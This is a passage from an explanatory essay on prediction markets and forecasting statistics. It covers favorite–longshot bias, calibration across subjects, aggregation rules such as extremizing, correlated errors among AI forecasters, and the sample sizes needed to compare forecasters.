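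Because no program on the list can exploit these prices, they converge, and in the limit they satisfy the laws of probability and are calibrated on suitable sequences of statements. For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this distant digit is a 7" approaches 10% for digits that the market hasn't had time to compute.

Logical induction has no useful convergence rate. In the limit, the price is 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every disprovable one. If a program could calculate how long a price takes to get close to its limit, it could also separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. Starting budgets are another obstacle, because dividing the money among infinitely many traders leaves most of them with tiny shares. In a Kelly market, a trader with a starting share of $2^{-1000}$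 could get 693 nats ahead of the price without violating the theorem's bound. Logical induction shows that a market can satisfy many standards of good reasoning at once, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many forecasts that takes.

### How overpriced are cheap contracts?

Betting markets have a long-known error called the *favorite–longshot bias*. Bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) lose more on average than bets on likely ones (favorites), so prices overstate small chances and understate large ones.

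The bias was strong on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts, counting both sides of each trade, at the close and up to ten days before. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The study's fitted line implies that a 5-cent "yes" contract wins about 3.4% of the time and a 95-cent one about 96.5%. Errors this small are hard to see on a calibration chart, but the 1.6-point error costs the buyer of the 5-cent contract almost a third of the stake.

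On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the favorite–longshot bias depend on how returns are averaged. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% with contracts weighted equally and 19.3% with dollars weighted equally. They gained 4.1% when the study grouped related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, and weighted the groups equally. Returns were worse in groups with many contracts and in groups where people spent the most on longshots. The next table gives returns on these purchases by subject.

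| Subject | Every contract equal | Every dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

Only politics and crypto show clear losses under both methods. Some of the other figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for sports runs from −75% to +111% when every dollar counts equally, because a few large winning bets can change the result.

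Measuring pricing errors by returns can also give a different result from measuring them by probabilities. With every contract counted equally, the cheap ones won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, but buyers lost 6.3%. A half-cent error is half the stake on a 1-cent contract but a sixteenth on an 8-cent contract, so the cheapest contracts dominate the average return.

The Kalshi losses probably look so much larger partly because the two studies measured them differently. Bürgi and colleagues counted every recorded price equally, however little money people had bet at it, and deducted fees. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted each contract's purchases by dollars and left out fees. The gap between 60% and 6% therefore doesn't mean that Polymarket's cheap contracts are ten times better priced.

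### Calibration by subject

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares calibration across subjects, using 353 million trades on both exchanges up to the end of 2025. The table compares the calibration errors on Kalshi with the bound $T^{-1/3}$ from Hart's proof, where $T$ is the number of markets.

| Subject | Markets | Calibration error per forecast | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6,609 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
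| Entertainment | 7,212 | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| Weather | 26,911 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Finance | 38,058 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Sports | 55,637 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Crypto | 76,181 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

The comparison is rough because Le groups prices into ten bands and weights them by trading volume, and many markets concern the same event. Still, five of the six subjects have errors well below what a forecaster could guarantee in the worst case after the same number of questions. The error for politics is more than twice as large, and a forecaster who knew nothing about politics could have guaranteed better calibration, though not more useful forecasts.

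Political prices are too close to 50%. To measure this, Le fits a curve that raises the odds implied by each price to a power. A power of 1 means prices need no such correction, a higher power means they are too close to 50%, and a lower power means they are too extreme. The next table uses these powers to show how often a contract priced at 70 cents on Kalshi would win, leaving aside any general tilt toward "yes" or "no".

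| Time before close | Politics | Sports | Crypto | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 76% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 78% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| 2 days to 1 week | 83% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Over 1 month | 81% | 81% | 76% | 76% |

More than a month ahead, prices in all four subjects are too close to 50%. Polymarket's political prices have the same problem as Kalshi's, with an average power of 1.45.

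Political prices on Kalshi are also less accurate in larger trades. A 70-cent price corresponds to a probability of about 73% in trades of a single contract and 81% in trades of more than 100. The Kelly theorem, by contrast, relies on money moving to people with better beliefs. The other subjects show little or no difference by trade size, and on Polymarket the difference in politics was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for dependence between trades in the same market.

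Bürgi and colleagues found that politics had one of the weakest biases on Kalshi, which seems to contradict this. Different averaging methods again explain at least part of the difference. They use prices from the last ten days of each market and weight them equally, while Le includes earlier prices and gives large trades more weight. Counting all trades equally lowers the average power for politics by 0.33.

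### Weather and sports near the end

Weather favorites can be overpriced, the opposite of the usual bias. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 2,189 markets on daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the daily peak, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Longshots were overpriced by only about 1 point, mostly 30 to 48 hours ahead. Kalshi's weather prices are also too extreme in the last hours, as the table shows.

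Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, by contrast, found small gains for people who bought weather favorites on Polymarket. But they counted only purchases at 90 cents or more and pooled all times before the close, so they could easily have missed an error that is largest at 70 to 90 cents in the final hours.

Betting against the overpriced favorites looked profitable in a test on July 2026 data, returning 51% after fees (confidence interval 2% to 103%). But the test covered only 184 trades and ignored the gap between buying and selling prices. A smooth correction fitted to earlier months didn't significantly improve the overall scores, since most prices in these markets were already close to calibrated.

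Sports markets are miscalibrated mainly in the last few minutes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analyzes 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from spring 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before the close, prices almost perfectly matched how often contracts won. In the last ten minutes of hockey games, contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. The fitted power for the last ten minutes ranged from 1.6 to 4.6 across leagues, while Le reports 1.10 for the last hour of all sports markets. The longer window includes many well-calibrated trades, which probably explains most of the difference.

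Moshrefi suggests that people with losing positions pay too much for insurance late in a game, but the data can't rule out other causes, such as informed traders leaving. Kalshi also sells *parlays*, which pay only if every team in the bet wins. A parlay costs more than the product of the prices of its individual bets, and the gap grows with the number of games. This happens even when the individual prices are well calibrated, so the extra cost comes from how traders price the combination.

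### Would more rounds remove the errors?

The Kelly theorem can help test whether the markets have had too little data. Suppose all cheap contracts cost 5 cents and win 3.4% of the time, as on Kalshi, and a Kelly bettor with 1% of the money knows this. After roughly 1,500 independent markets, the bettor would own half of the money, and the price would be halfway to the right value. Kalshi's sample contains 12,403 separate events, which would be more than enough to remove most of the bias if the market worked as the theorem assumes.

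More trading doesn't remove the bias either. Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in all five, only slightly weaker in the busiest group than in the quietest. On Polymarket, bets on the longshots with the most previous trading lost 29 cents per dollar, compared with 4 cents for those with the least.

Exploiting the bias is also risky and hard to do with large sums. Traders who posted offers on Kalshi and bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% per contract on average, but the standard deviation was 33%. Little money could be made at the best prices, and anyone investing a large sum would have had to accept worse ones. Meanwhile, people who lose money on longshots can deposit more, and new customers can replace those who leave, so the influence of longshot bettors doesn't shrink as it does in the theorem.

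Fees alone can't explain the bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on longshots in Polymarket's fee-free markets, and among buyers who posted their own offers as well as those who accepted someone else's. Bürgi and colleagues' model of Kalshi couldn't reproduce the pattern from disagreement and fees without a small error in people's beliefs. The model fits well if the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true chance to 50%, which means people on average think a 5% chance is 9%.

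For contracts that pay out months later, much of the pricing error arises because buyers' money is locked up until payment. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" traded at about 96 cents for months. A buyer would earn 4.2%, but only after tying up the money for most of the year, so the price doesn't imply that anyone saw a 4% chance of "yes". Among contracts above 90 cents, the gap between prices and outcomes grew with the time to payment. Allowing for a yearly return of 3% to 7% removed between 48% and 88% of that growth. But over the ten days before the close, even a 7% yearly return lowers a price by only 0.2%, so locked-up money can't explain the bias on Kalshi.

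Some Polymarket events let traders free part of their money early by combining contracts on several outcomes. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in these events traded closer to $1, as their explanation predicts. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost 26 cents per dollar in these events, compared with 10 cents elsewhere. Gebele and Matthes measured the highest prices for a given time to payment, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured average returns on all cheap purchases, so both findings can be right if the bias has several causes.

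A shortage of data also limits the studies themselves. After Le accounted for dependence between trades on the same event, about half of the variation in calibration between subjects, times and trade sizes turned out to be noise. Some biases may also fade with experience. Kalshi's was still there in early 2025, though less than half as strong as in 2024. But most of the remaining errors seem to come from beliefs, fees, thin trading and locked-up money. A platform can reduce some of them by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi does, or by lowering its fees. Without such changes, a price of 4 cents on a disaster next year may overstate its probability, because most of the price may reflect the interest traders lose while their money is locked up.

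## How much data does it take to learn how to combine forecasts?

A market combines forecasts automatically, because traders with more money move the price further. Someone who simply has several forecasts of the same event must choose an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns them into one. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, give the example of a search engine that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 40%, a phone app that puts it at 85%, and a friend with expertise in meteorology who says 65%. Four common rules give these answers:

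| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 63% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 65% |
| Average of log-odds | Average $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and convert back to a probability | 66% |
| Extremized average | Multiply the average log-odds by √3 before converting back | 75% |

The log-odds of an event are 0 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. *Extremizing* multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes it toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

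The first three rules nearly agree about the rain, but they can differ a lot when one forecast is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives the example of combining forecasts of 0.1% and 50%. The mean is 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3%. The lower figure makes sense if the first forecaster has strong evidence against the event and the second has none, but it is far too low if the first forecaster is merely overconfident.

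### When to extremize

Suppose a bank launches a new kind of loan and regards every default rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Two analysts have each followed two borrowers, all of whom defaulted, so by Bayes' rule each analyst gives the next borrower a 75% chance of default. If the analysts followed different borrowers, someone who had seen all four defaults would put the chance at 83%. If they had one borrower in common, someone with both samples would put it at 80%. If they followed the same two borrowers, the combined forecast would be 75%, which is also the average of the analysts' forecasts.

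*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses models of this kind to explain when extremizing works. Each forecast combines the base rate, which all the forecasters know, with the forecaster's own evidence. Averaging the forecasts gives the base rate as much weight as it has in a single forecast, although the combined evidence is stronger. Extremizing corrects this if the forecasters have different evidence. The more evidence they share, the smaller the correction should be, and sometimes the average is already too extreme.

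The correction should also start from the base rate instead of 50%. Suppose the forecasters' evidence is *independent given the outcome*, which means that once we know whether it rained, learning one forecaster's evidence doesn't help us predict another's. The best way to combine $n$ calibrated forecasts is then to add up their log-odds and subtract $n-1$ times the log-odds of the base rate. If it rains on half of all days, the three rain forecasts combine to 88%. If it rains on 70% of days, they combine to 56%, because an average forecast of 63% is then evidence that rain is less likely than usual.

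This matters most for rare events. Suppose three forecasters each give 1% to an event with a base rate of 0.1%. Each has evidence that makes the event about ten times as likely as usual. If their evidence is independent, the best combined forecast is 51%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of √3 gives 0.035%, which is lower than the base rate. If all three read the same report, the best combined forecast is still 1%. The user can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these situations applies.

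The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, gave more weight to people with better records and then extremized the average. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremizing generally improved the project's averages. Teams of *superforecasters*, people the project picked for their top accuracy in earlier rounds, needed little or no extremizing. Their forecasts had already converged and were probably close to the best anyone could make from the team's information.

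The project reported that the median forecast of its superforecasters was 35% to 72% ahead of any other research team. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that a flaw in the tournament's scoring rule might account for 10% to 20%, which would still leave the project in first place. But selection, training and teamwork also contributed, so the lead doesn't measure the value of the aggregation rule.

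Extremizing has had mixed results for AI forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages ten runs on each question. The average was much more accurate than a single run, and extremizing it brought the system level with superforecasters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), extremizing another system's averages by a factor of √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The extremizing factor has to suit the system, and choosing it well takes data.

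### Learning the best rule from past cases

Lin and Chen ask how many past cases someone needs to learn the best rule for combining forecasts without knowing how the forecasters' information overlaps. Each case consists of all the forecasts and the outcome. The paper assumes that the forecasters are calibrated and that future cases resemble past ones. The learned rule's expected Brier score must be at most $\varepsilon$ worse than that of the best possible rule. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows a typical difference of ten percentage points between the two rules' forecasts.

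A small example shows why this can take so much data. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each give a 70% chance of rain on half of the days and 30% on the other half, and we want to know the chance of rain when both say 70%.

- If they always agree, they have the same information, and the chance is 70%.
- If their evidence is independent given the outcome, it is 84%.
- If they disagree on 60% of days, and it rains on half of those, it is 100%.

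In the last case, each forecaster's record is perfectly calibrated, so the user can't find the right answer from their individual records and has to look at past days on which both said 70%. Two forecasters with two possible forecasts each can produce only four combinations, but ten can produce 1,024. If there are no limits on how the forecasters' information can overlap, each combination may need its own estimate.

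For $n$ forecasters who each have $m$ possible signals, Lin and Chen prove that the number of cases needed is at least of order $m^{n-2}/\varepsilon$ and at most of order $m^n/\varepsilon^2$. If the signals are independent given the outcome, this exponential growth disappears, because the best rule is the formula given earlier, in which only the base rate is unknown. Fitting the base rate takes at least about $1/\varepsilon$ cases and at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The next table uses $m=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, sets constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms.

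| Forecasters | Any overlap: at least | Any overlap: enough | Independent evidence: enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1.25 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 12,500 | 31 million | 10,000 |
| 10 | 39 million | 98 billion | 10,000 |

The last column doesn't grow with the number of forecasters, which is surprising because the formula subtracts the base rate's log-odds $n-1$ times, so the effect of a small error in the base rate grows with $n$. Estimating the base rate precisely enough to get every possible combination of forecasts right would take a number of cases that grows with $n^2$. Lin and Chen avoid this by requiring accuracy only on average over the combinations that occur.

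Real studies have much less data. Lin and Chen list several well-known ones with between 24 and 100 past cases, including two on Good Judgment Project forecasts with 69 and 87 cases. Nobody could learn a general rule from so few cases, so people choose a simple family of rules and estimate one or a few numbers.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts often beats a weighted average whose weights were carefully fitted to past data, even when there are only a few weights to estimate. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) attributes the best-known explanation to Smith and Wallis, who showed that the noise in estimated weights can reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it.

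Take two unbiased temperature forecasters. Ana's squared error averages 1.0 and Ben's averages 1.2. They often err in the same direction, and the product of their errors averages 0.6. If Ana's forecast gets weight $w$ and Ben's gets $1-w$, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$V(w)=V^*+D\,(w-w^*)^2.$$

Here $w^*$ is the best weight, $V^*$ is the error at that weight, and $D$ is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. In this example $w^*=0.6$, $V^*=0.84$ and $D=1$. Equal weights reduce the error from Ana's 1.0 to 0.85, and the best weight would reduce it by only another 0.01.

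A weight estimated from $T$ past days varies around 0.6 with a variance of about $V^*/(TD)$, which adds about $V^*/T$ to the expected error.

| Past days | Typical error in the weight | Error with estimated weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.882 | 0.850 |
| 84 | 0.10 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.842 | 0.850 |

With fewer than about 84 days of data, the plain average is better, even though Ana is the better forecaster. With ten forecasters there are nine weights to estimate, and the noise in those estimates adds about nine times as much error.

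Yes-or-no questions require more data, because even an excellent forecast has a large squared error when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the best mixture of two forecasters has a Brier score of 0.15, their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points ($D=0.01$), and the best weight is again 0.6. Equal weights then give a Brier score only 0.0001 worse than the best weights do, so estimated weights need about 1,500 resolved questions to match equal weights. If the best mixture puts all the weight on one forecaster, about 60 questions are enough. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly finds, in general terms, that weights have to be surprisingly different before a test can detect a meaningful difference in accuracy.

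Estimated weights do better with long records or very unequal forecasters. In all four weather and electricity series in the section on regret, exponential weights beat the plain average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found a large gain from only 160 past questions. He asked 15 language models without search tools about events on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On 94 later questions, their plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, and a logistic regression that weighted the models scored 0.241.

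But a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the plain average did worse than always forecasting 50%, and the weighted average did only slightly better. The regression beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its gain came from avoiding a few large errors. Douven found a formula that uses only two of the models and scored 0.243, nearly the same as the regression. That formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so much of the gain from learning may come from toning down overconfident forecasts. Averaging log-odds, which gives more influence to extreme forecasts, did worse than the mean for these models.

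### No-regret weights for averaging log-odds

A forecaster can also learn the weights online and measure regret against the best fixed weights in hindsight. For a weighted mean of probabilities, some algorithms have regret under the log score that grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

Neyman and Roughgarden use an example with two experts to show that no algorithm for averaging log-odds can guarantee low regret against every sequence of forecasts and outcomes. In the first round, the algorithm must give at least one expert half the weight or more. An opponent who controls the sequence makes that expert give a probability of $e^{-T}$ to something that then happens, where $T$ is the number of forecasts, while the other expert says 50%. With $T=100$, the combined forecast has a log score of about 50 or higher on this question. If the second expert is perfect from then on, the algorithm can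 never make up the loss, and its regret per forecast stays near 0.5 or higher however large $T$ is.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every expert is calibrated. The opponent can still choose how the experts' forecasts depend on each other, but when an expert says 0.1%, the event must have a 0.1% chance of happening. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and adjusts them after each outcome in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The same rate holds for imperfectly calibrated experts if none of them understates a probability by more than a fixed factor.

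The bound also grows with the number of experts. With ten experts and constants of 1, it takes about 180 million forecasts for the bound to fall to 0.05 per forecast. The algorithm may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem's assumption is also hard to check for rare events, because an expert could understate their probability by a large factor for years before anyone noticed.

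### Ten bots or 274?

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI forecasters ("bots") and compares them with a team of ten professional human forecasters. It combines a team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median. A score of zero means the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

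The spring tournament had shown a similar pattern with 173 bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then leveled off at about 50. Only 99 questions counted toward these scores, so the differences among the small teams could easily be noise.

Metaculus chose the team members by their results on other questions in the same tournament that the professionals didn't answer. This is in effect a very simple way to learn weights, in which ten bots get equal weight and the rest get none. It excludes clearly worse forecasters without estimating 173 separate weights from about 200 questions. Equal weights work well when the forecasters have similar skill, as Ana and Ben do, but the many weak bots in the full field can shift the median if their errors mostly go in the same direction.

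### How many forecasters are there really?

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between forecasters. Suppose $k$ forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of $r$. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as an average of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

forecasters with independent errors. This *effective number* can't exceed $1/r$, however many forecasters there are. With a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters count as 3.6 and a thousand count as almost 5.

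Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of models with equally correlated errors would count as at most 1.3. All three also gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove this shared bias.

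Spiro contrasts the correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The 0.77 also partly reflects luck. Two forecasters who both say 50% for a fair coin make identical errors on every toss, although neither could have made a better forecast. Luck can't explain all of the models' error, because the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions and the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18.

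Testing which combinations are most accurate gives better evidence. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same research on 113 questions and tried all 101 ways of forming a team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. They scored accuracy on a scale where always saying 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. The highest-scoring team had two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

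Without Grok 4, the best possible team scored about 1.7 points lower, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the team's score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains may not carry over to new questions.

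Bots that companies build on the same few models therefore provide fewer independent opinions than there are bots. Running one model several times, as AIA Forecaster does, reduces random variation but not the errors the model makes every time. If ten bots built on the same model all put the chance of a disaster at 1%, their agreement is little reason to extremize the forecast or to trust it more than a single bot's. Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice tests and on rating résumés, and found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

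## How many resolved questions does it take to check a forecaster?

The guarantees discussed so far apply to known algorithms, but someone who buys forecasts can usually judge them only by a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on $n$ independent questions, and such events happen 30% of the time in the long run. The observed share has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3\times 0.7/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way takes about 320 questions, all with a 30% forecast. Ten points takes about 80, and one point about 8,000. Checking every multiple of 10% from 10% to 90% to within five points takes about 2,500 questions, almost nine times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

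### Measured calibration error is too high

Small samples make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. The forecaster in the ten-day example had a calibration error of 1.0. Even if the true chances of rain had been exactly 80% and 20%, as it forecast, its error would have averaged 1.3 over many such ten-day periods, because the number of rainy days in a group of five often differs from the number expected. The errors of the two groups can't cancel, since the definition counts every gap as positive.

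With 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins (ranges of probability such as 20% to 30%), a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an average error of about 0.10 per forecast. For $m$ bins and $T$ questions, this error is roughly $0.32\sqrt{m/T}$. The next table uses ten bins.

| Questions | Average error from chance alone | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
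| 287 | 0.059 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

By the same formula, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.004 in Kalshi's 76,181 crypto markets, about half of the 0.007 that Le measured. In the politics markets, it would produce an error of 0.012, about a tenth of the measured 0.117.

The bias also distorts comparisons. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the overestimate can differ from model to model. If one forecaster uses five probabilities and another uses 20, the second will have about twice the measured error by chance over the same number of questions, even if both are perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warns that users may pick the worse model because of this bias.

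The correction is simplest for squared errors. If a share $q$ of the $n$ events in a bin happened and the forecast was $p$, the corrected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2-\frac{q(1-q)}{n-1}.$$

Suppose 4 out of 10 events with a forecast of 30% happened. Subtracting the correction of 0.027 from the squared gap of 0.010 gives −0.017, so the record gives no evidence of miscalibration. If 40 out of 100 happened, the result is 0.0076, which corresponds to an error of about nine percentage points. The estimate has to be able to fall below zero because otherwise it would be too high on average for a perfect forecaster. There is no such simple formula for absolute errors, so *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* estimates the bias by simulation and subtracts it. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a range for the squared error instead of a single figure.

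A formal test can use simulation too. It keeps the forecasts, draws random outcomes as if every stated probability were right, and computes the calibration error, repeating this thousands of times. If the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The last column of the table gives approximate thresholds for this test. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests without an adjustment for luck like this one reject well-calibrated models too often.

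How many questions a test needs depends on the pattern of errors. If every forecast is five points too high, comparing the number of events with the sum of the forecasts gives an 80% chance of detecting the problem with about 530 questions. If the forecasts are five points too high in some bins and too low in others, the errors may cancel out in the totals. A test that adds up the squared gaps in ten bins then needs roughly 760 questions.

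### Two forecasters on the same questions

A Brier score from a single question is very noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports an average of 0.157 for a group of experts on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019, which implies a standard deviation of 0.24 across questions. If two such forecasters answered different questions, detecting a true difference of 0.017 between them would take about 3,000 questions each.

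Far fewer are enough if both answer the same questions, because a surprising outcome then hurts both scores. Let $d$ be the true difference in average score and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The required number of questions is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

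The spread $s$ depends mainly on how far apart the forecasts are. For forecasts $p$ and $p'$ and outcome $y$, the difference in Brier score is $(p-p')(p+p'-2y)$. The outcome can change this difference by twice the gap between the forecasts, so its standard deviation equals the gap for a 50% event and is smaller for other probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* uses this to put an upper limit on the effect of luck. If forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of the average difference over 100 questions is at most 0.01.

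| Spread $s$ | $d=0.017$ | $d=0.01$ | $d=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 115 | 330 | 1,300 |
| 0.10 | 270 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 0.15 | 610 | 1,800 | 7,100 |

The first row uses real data from ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the benchmark's questions from prediction platforms. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 on 57 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval implies a spread of about 0.065, so a reliable test of a lead this size needs about 115 questions. A test with 57 would reach significance only about half the time.

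In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) assume a typical gap of 0.15 between an AI forecaster and the market. They calculate that detecting a lead of 0.02 takes 350 questions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes 1,392. These figures are a little lower than the formula's because they are for a one-sided test, which checks only for a lead. In their simulation of 350 questions, three artificial forecasters beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was significant.

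Even a perfect forecaster can need many questions to prove it is better than another. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster always says 50% while the other always says 60%. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 every time, and the second averages 0.26. *Who has the best probabilities?* calculates that the second still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. By the formula, a reliable test takes about 780 questions. If the second forecaster says 55%, it takes about 3,100, because halving the gap between the forecasts halves the spread of the score differences but cuts their average to a quarter.

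Simulations with more varied questions produce similar results. In Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a perfect forecaster competes with others whose forecasts contain random errors. One that is off by 6.5 percentage points on average wins about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

Small margins in real tournaments are therefore weak evidence of skill. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, Niall MacKay reports that he won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches. He estimates that a margin above 0.02 would have been convincing, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

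Analysts often use a *bootstrap* instead of a formula. *AIA Forecaster* computes the difference in Brier score on each question, shifts these differences so that they average zero, and draws 10,000 random samples from them. The p-value is the share of samples whose average is at least as extreme as the observed average. This method accounts for luck in the questions but not for any variation in the model's answers between runs.

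A non-significant difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the comparison between the leading AI system and superforecasters has a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equality or a modest lead for either side. Metaculus's comparisons of AI teams with professionals also have wide intervals. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a gap of −8.9 points for late 2024, with an interval from −18.8 to 1. That gap isn't significant, but its interval includes −17.7, the significant gap in the following quarter.

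### Related questions and early answers

These sample sizes assume independent questions. Metaculus once asked, for each of 15 countries, whether that country would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of 2024. If the strain spread, many of the answers would be yes, so a forecaster who was right about the spread would get credit on many questions for one correct judgment.

The formula for the effective number of forecasters in the previous section also works for questions, with $r$ as the correlation between their score differences. With a correlation of 0.2, 15 questions count as about four independent ones. Metaculus's rule of thumb gives each question in a group of $N$ logically related ones a weight of $\log_2(N+1)/(N+1)$, so three questions count as 1.5 and 15 count as 3.75. By this rule, a test that needs 610 independent questions would need about 2,400 if they came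 in groups of 15.

The weights depend partly on judgment, but they can change a ranking considerably. In Metaculus's first AI tournament, one bot did badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Counting these three as 1.5 questions and reweighting the others moved it from 13th place to 6th. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

Checking too early can favor the wrong forecaster. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?", and each event has a 20% chance. After a year, about two events have happened, and no question has yet resolved as "no". On the resolved questions, a forecaster who correctly said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, while one who said 50% has 0.25 (lower is better). The 50% forecaster stays ahead until the deadline, when all the questions have resolved and the 20% forecaster's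 score falls to 0.16, while the other's remains 0.25. Metaculus therefore left early-resolving questions out of its analysis until their scheduled end.

### Many entrants

When enough forecasters enter a contest, some will look significantly better than the benchmark by luck. If 100 forecasters are all exactly as good as the market, and each has a 2.5% chance of a falsely significant lead, there is a 92% chance that at least one will have such a lead.

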